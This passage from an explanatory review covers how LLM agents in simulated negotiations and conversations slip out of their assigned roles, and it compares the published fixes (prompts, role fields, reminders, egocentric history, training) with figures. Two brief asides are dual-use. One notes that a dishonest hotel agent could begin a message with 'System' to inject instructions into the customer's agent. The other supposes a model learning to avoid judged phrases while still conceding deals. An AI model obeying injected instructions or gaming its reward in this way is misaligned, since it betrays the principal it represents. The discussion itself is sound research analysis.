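Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a model at 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at 7 where it is. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their earlier data and applied the limit in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

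Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful character, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. When a simulated user believed that Qwen was becoming conscious, the uncapped model encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives, while the capped model gave more measured answers.

In these failures, a model moves away from the assistant. A model playing a customer moves towards the assistant when it starts offering further help, so a lower limit would not stop that drift and might make the customer's role harder to keep. In one conversation in the paper, the researchers told Qwen to play a dishonest information broker. Questions about the broker's past kept Qwen away from the assistant's end, but requests for practical explanations gradually moved it back. Hotel bookings consist largely of practical questions,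 which may be one reason why customers slip into the assistant's manner.

Replacing "min" with "max" makes the formula set an upper limit instead. That might stop a simulated customer from becoming too much like an assistant, though the researchers tested only the lower limit. Steering a model away from the assistant also has risks. With moderate steering, Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, models often began to write in a mystical or theatrical style. The axis may also be too coarse to catch a buyer's agent that starts speaking for the seller, since both roles are businesslike and could sit near the assistant's end.

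## Can prompts, message formats or training prevent it?

The easiest remedy is a clearer system prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared three versions, and the table quotes a line from each for the hotel customer.

| Version | Line from the prompt |
|---|---|
| Bare role | "You are a customer agent" |
| Role with context and intent | "Act as someone who needs accommodation" |
| Role with an explicit boundary | "you are not responsible for the hotel's business success" |

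Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of sales conversations, whichever version of the prompt it received. Some other models improved modestly, and OpenAI's models responded inconsistently. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but probably can't eliminate it. They compare echoing to hallucination, in which a model states invented facts, because both seem to come from the model rather than the prompt.

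These prompts clearly failed with Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the experiment is a weak test of prompting in general. The researchers say the boundary version tells the customer not to adopt the partner's role or language, but the prompt they print covers only whose interests the customer serves. A customer could obey it and still write "We look forward to welcoming you".

Other lines in the customer's prompt may push the model towards the seller's role. In the instructions shared by all three versions, the customer earns a commission and has "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", although a guest can't assign rooms. The scoring scheme lists money saved under "Profit", and the hotel's instructions contain a very similar line about flexibility in pricing, so the researchers may have adapted one prompt from the other. The boundary version adds the contradiction mentioned earlier about whether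 the room is for the agent or for a human client.

The versions also differ in more than the boundary. According to the main text, each version adds to the one before, but the boundary prompt in the appendix leaves out the sentence about needing accommodation. The hotel's prompt also has three matching versions, so if the researchers changed both prompts together, either one could have caused a difference in echoing.

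A stronger test would be to rewrite the whole prompt from the customer's point of view and state directly that every message goes to the hotel and that the customer never offers a room, sets a price or confirms a booking. That might still fail, since GPT-4o usually answered its own quiz question even with a carefully chosen prompt. Shekkizhar and colleagues also point out that the writer of such a specific prompt must know who the agent's partner will be. An agent that books travel might deal with a hotel, an airline and another traveller's agent on the same day.

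### Naming the role before each message

Making the agent state its role in every reply worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, one for a short description of the agent's role and one for the message. The software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, the judge flagged echoing in 9% of conversations across the three sales tasks.

The test covered 24 pairings of OpenAI's models and Claude Sonnet-4. The researchers left out the Gemini models because they failed when they had to combine tools with the new format. The total of 24 would fit 12 customers each facing two sellers, GPT-4o and GPT-5, if Gemini-2.5-Pro was also dropped as a seller. Because of the exclusion, the results don't show whether the format would help Gemini-2.5-Flash, the model that needed help the most.

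Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report how often the same pairings echoed without the new format. Comparing 9% with the average of about 33% for reasoning models would exaggerate the effect, because the Gemini models raise that average. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the others:

- At each level of reasoning effort, the average probably covers o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet-4 and the two Gemini models. If the five count equally, an average of 32.8% means that their rates add up to 164 percentage points.
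- Gemini-2.5-Flash contributes about 69 of those points.
- Gemini-2.5-Pro contributes at least 14, because its rates in the three tasks differed by about 43 points and its average can't be lower than a third of that.
- This leaves at most 81 points for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet-4, or 27% each on average. If Gemini-2.5-Pro's rate was 40%, they averaged 18%.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no reasoning setting, averaged about 33% and 9%, so including them wouldn't change the estimate much. The structured reply probably reduced echoing from about 20% to 9%, a fall of about half rather than almost three-quarters. But about half of the remaining 9% could be false alarms by the judge, in which case the real rate fell further, to perhaps 5%.

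The format may work because the model writes its role, such as "customer agent", right before its message, which reminds it of the role even when the system prompt is far back. But a fixed format might also make a model write more carefully in general. A control experiment could test this by requiring a field unrelated to roles, such as the date. If echoing fell just as much, the role statement would not be the reason.

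Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report what agents wrote in the role field when they echoed, which would also be useful to know. If an agent playing the customer usually identifies itself as the hotel when it echoes, software could catch the mistake and request another reply before the hotel agent receives anything. If it identifies itself as the customer and then welcomes the guest anyway, checking the field wouldn't reveal the mistake.

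### A reminder that leaked into the conversation

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried reminding the agent of its role during the conversation, but this made the problem worse. Every few turns, their software added text to the agent's last message in its history: the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction", followed by the identity description from the agent's prompt.

The agent began to write the heading in its own messages. In the printed example, the hotel received a message in which a customer said "You're all set for your stay", offered further help, and ended with the heading and "You are a customer agent."

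The agent copied the reminder because language models tend to continue patterns, and its last message now ended with a heading and a statement of identity. The copied reminder didn't help because the agent had already written like a receptionist before it reached the heading. The structured reply avoids this problem if the agent fills in its role first.

Shekkizhar and colleagues write that the refresh often increased role confusion, but they don't report rates with and without it. Their experience is a good reason not to edit an agent's past messages, but it is weak evidence about reminders that reach the agent in another way.

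### When to remind a model, and of what

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, put each reminder in a separate message that only the agent could see, instead of editing the agent's own messages. They removed the reminder after the agent's next reply. Because the agent never saw itself writing a reminder, it had no example to copy.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day, and DeepSeek played the friend. After every four messages, all four models rated the student on 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 54. The raters saw only those four messages, not the student's instructions. The experiment produced 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each.

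Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the visible symptoms disappeared. Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of reminder. The first was a fixed two-sentence request to remember the persona, and the second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate copy of DeepSeek read the recent messages and the ratings, then wrote a few sentences on which symptoms the student should show more or less. The researchers sent reminders either on a fixed schedule, after messages 8, 16 and 24, or on an adaptive one, whenever the score was about 4.3 points or more from its starting value.

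| Reminder | Schedule | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Adaptive | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | Adaptive | 18.9 | 87% |

The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. The adaptive schedule had no clear overall advantage over the fixed one, and it typically sent four or five general reminders, compared with three. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence request. The request made no significant difference for students with moderate symptoms.

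The 87% for tailored instructions probably overstates how well they work, because the instructions were based on the same 18 symptoms that the raters scored. No human checked whether the student seemed more believable. The model writing the instructions also had information that the other reminders did not use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of specific advice from that of the extra information.

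General reminders seem to wear off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the software had just repeated the persona, and fell by 5.2 points when it had not. The second figure includes the early drop before any reminder, which exaggerates the contrast. Repeating the persona five times instead of three reduced the total fall in the score only slightly, from 13.1 points to 12.7.

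These results concern persona drift and don't include a rate of role reversal, because a student who stops showing symptoms is still a student. In the Salesforce conversations, the first slip came about two turns before the end on average, so a monitor that checked every four messages would often react after the agents had agreed on a deal. In a negotiation, the monitor would need to check each message before the software sent it.

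The way the reminder is delivered would also need to change. Leins and colleagues sent it as a message labeled "user" that began with the word "System". In a negotiation, the hotel's messages are also labeled "user", so a dishonest hotel could begin a message with "System" and try to give the customer's agent new instructions.

### Giving each agent its own view of the conversation

The table shows egocentric history applied to the start of SPASM's conversation about financial planning, just before the client's model writes its second message. The ordinary transcript is assumed to use the common layout, with the client as "user" and the responder as "assistant".

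| Message | Ordinary transcript | Client's egocentric history |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The responder asks what the client wants to talk about | assistant | user |
| 2. The client feels overwhelmed by financial planning | user | assistant |
| 3. The responder suggests starting with goals and monthly savings | assistant | user |
| 4. The client's next message, which the model now has to write | assistant | assistant |

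In the ordinary transcript, the model playing the client has to write its next message under the responder's label, right after the responder has made a suggestion. In the real conversation, the client's model then made another suggestion itself. The egocentric history gives the model's next message the same label as its own earlier message expressing a worry.

The responder's model gets the same labels in both formats, so a developer who checks only the responder's side won't notice a problem.

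When Luo and Laban changed only the format, the human echoing rate fell to zero in all nine pairings, from between 9% and 82%. Persona drift did not always decrease. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played both parts, the client's answers about its motivation drifted about as much as before.

If a pairing had no cases in its 150 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The uncertainty may be larger, because those conversations involved only 50 personas. Luo and Laban set the temperature to 0, so the model nearly always picked the most likely next piece of text, and the three conversations with each persona may have been almost identical. If so, the sample is closer to 50 conversations, and with no cases in 50 the true rate could be as high as about 7%. Even so, the improvement for two copies of GPT-4o-mini, the pairing with the most echoing, is far too large to be chance.

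### Would this work outside SPASM?

Egocentric history doesn't help a team whose software already labels the history correctly. The Salesforce team's software seems to have done so, even in the pairings that used structured replies, and some of its customers still echoed. Egocentric history therefore seems to fix one serious mistake but not any other causes.

SPASM's result is also hard to generalize because both agents played casual human speakers, so the responder's role had little that the client could clearly take over. A model playing a hotel customer has many more ways to speak as the hotel, such as offering rooms, quoting prices or giving the standard welcome.

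Some of the echoing in SPASM may have been reversion to the assistant role. Luo and Laban treat the client's "I'm here for you" as typical of the responder, but they had told the responder to play a casual peer and not to be overly supportive. The sentence fits a helpful assistant better than such a peer. If such cases were common, correct labels can also prevent reversion to the assistant role, at least in conversations like these.

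### Training a model to keep its role

Developers can also train the model to stay in its role. Leins and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward models for staying consistent with a persona over several turns. Inconsistency fell by more than 55%. A simulated student who began tutoring the teacher would presumably count as inconsistent, but so might one who changed hobbies. The overall figure doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell from it how much role reversal changed.

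Leins and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Scarlatos and colleagues that used real tutoring conversations to evaluate simulated students. Prompted models did poorly on measures of language, behavior and thinking. Models with further training did better but still fell short. These measures, too, mostly assess how realistic the simulated student is rather than whether it has switched to the tutor's role.

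The quiz test by Naous and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because models trained on real users' messages did far better on it than prompted assistants. Gul and colleagues' reward rule, mentioned earlier, targets the same failure during training.

Both methods produce simulated users, which have an easier task than a company's buying agent. A buying agent has to stay in the customer role while it uses tools and bargains with another model, and training a model to write like a member of the public might make it worse at that. Shekkizhar and colleagues think a full solution will probably require training on conversations between agents, but they didn't test this.

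A reward for keeping a role would also depend on the judge that gives it. If the judge mainly looks for phrases such as "our hotel", a model could learn to avoid those phrases while still agreeing to whatever the seller wants. Researchers would need to check the deals the model makes as well as its language.

Other researchers have changed how models distribute attention. Leins and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues that protects the system prompt's share of attention as a conversation grows. Another method, by Robinette and colleagues (2026), processes instructions and conversation in separate attention pathways. Both require access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Google don't have. They would help most if fading attention were the main cause of role reversal, but SPASM's results are evidence against that. Activation capping, in the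 form researchers have tested, is also unlikely to help a model playing a customer stay in that role.

### The measures side by side

The table lists the measures that have published figures or a baseline that can be estimated. The last three rows give the fall in the ADHD score from one rating to the next after message 8, so they can't be compared with the percentages above them.

| What changed | Models | What the figure measures | Without the change | With the change | Who judged |
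|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context or a boundary added to the prompt | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Echoing | 64–73% across all versions | No clear improvement | GPT-4o |
| Role stated in every reply | OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet-4 | Echoing | Perhaps 20% (estimate) | 9% | GPT-4o |
| Egocentric history | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus | Echoing | 9–82% | 0% | Human annotators |
| Training on real users' messages | Three user-trained models, compared with four prompted assistants | Answering one's own quiz question | 20–61% | 2–9% | Scored by whether the message gave the answer |
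| Two-sentence reminder | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B | Fall in ADHD score | 2.39 points | 1.74–1.86 points | The same four models |
| Whole persona repeated | The same four models | Fall in ADHD score | 2.39 points | 1.47–1.56 points | The same four models |
| Tailored instruction | The same four models | Fall in ADHD score | 2.39 points | 0.32 points | The same four models |
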